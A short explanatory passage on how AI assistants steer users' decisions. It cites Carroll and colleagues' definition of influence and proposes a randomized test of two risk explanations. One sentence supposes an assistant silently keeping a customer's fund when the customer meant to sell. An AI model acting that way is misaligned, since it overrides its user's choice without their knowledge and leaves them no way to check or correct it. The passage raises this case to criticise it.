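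Informing people does steer them, but it is not equivalent to acting silently. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any change from how a person's judgements would have developed without the system, so telling someone the correct date of their court hearing and deceiving them about it both count. The customer who reads a warning about panic selling can check it, ask for the other side, or sell anyway. If the assistant silently keeps the fund, the customer can do none of these things until they discover what happened.

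Developers can also measure how much an assistant steers customers by randomly giving them one of two accurate explanations of the risks. If 60% still sell after reading one and only 35% after reading the other, the choice of explanation changes the decisions of at least a quarter of customers. The test doesn't show which group chose better, but developers who use the explanation customers like best would be making many of those decisions for the customers.
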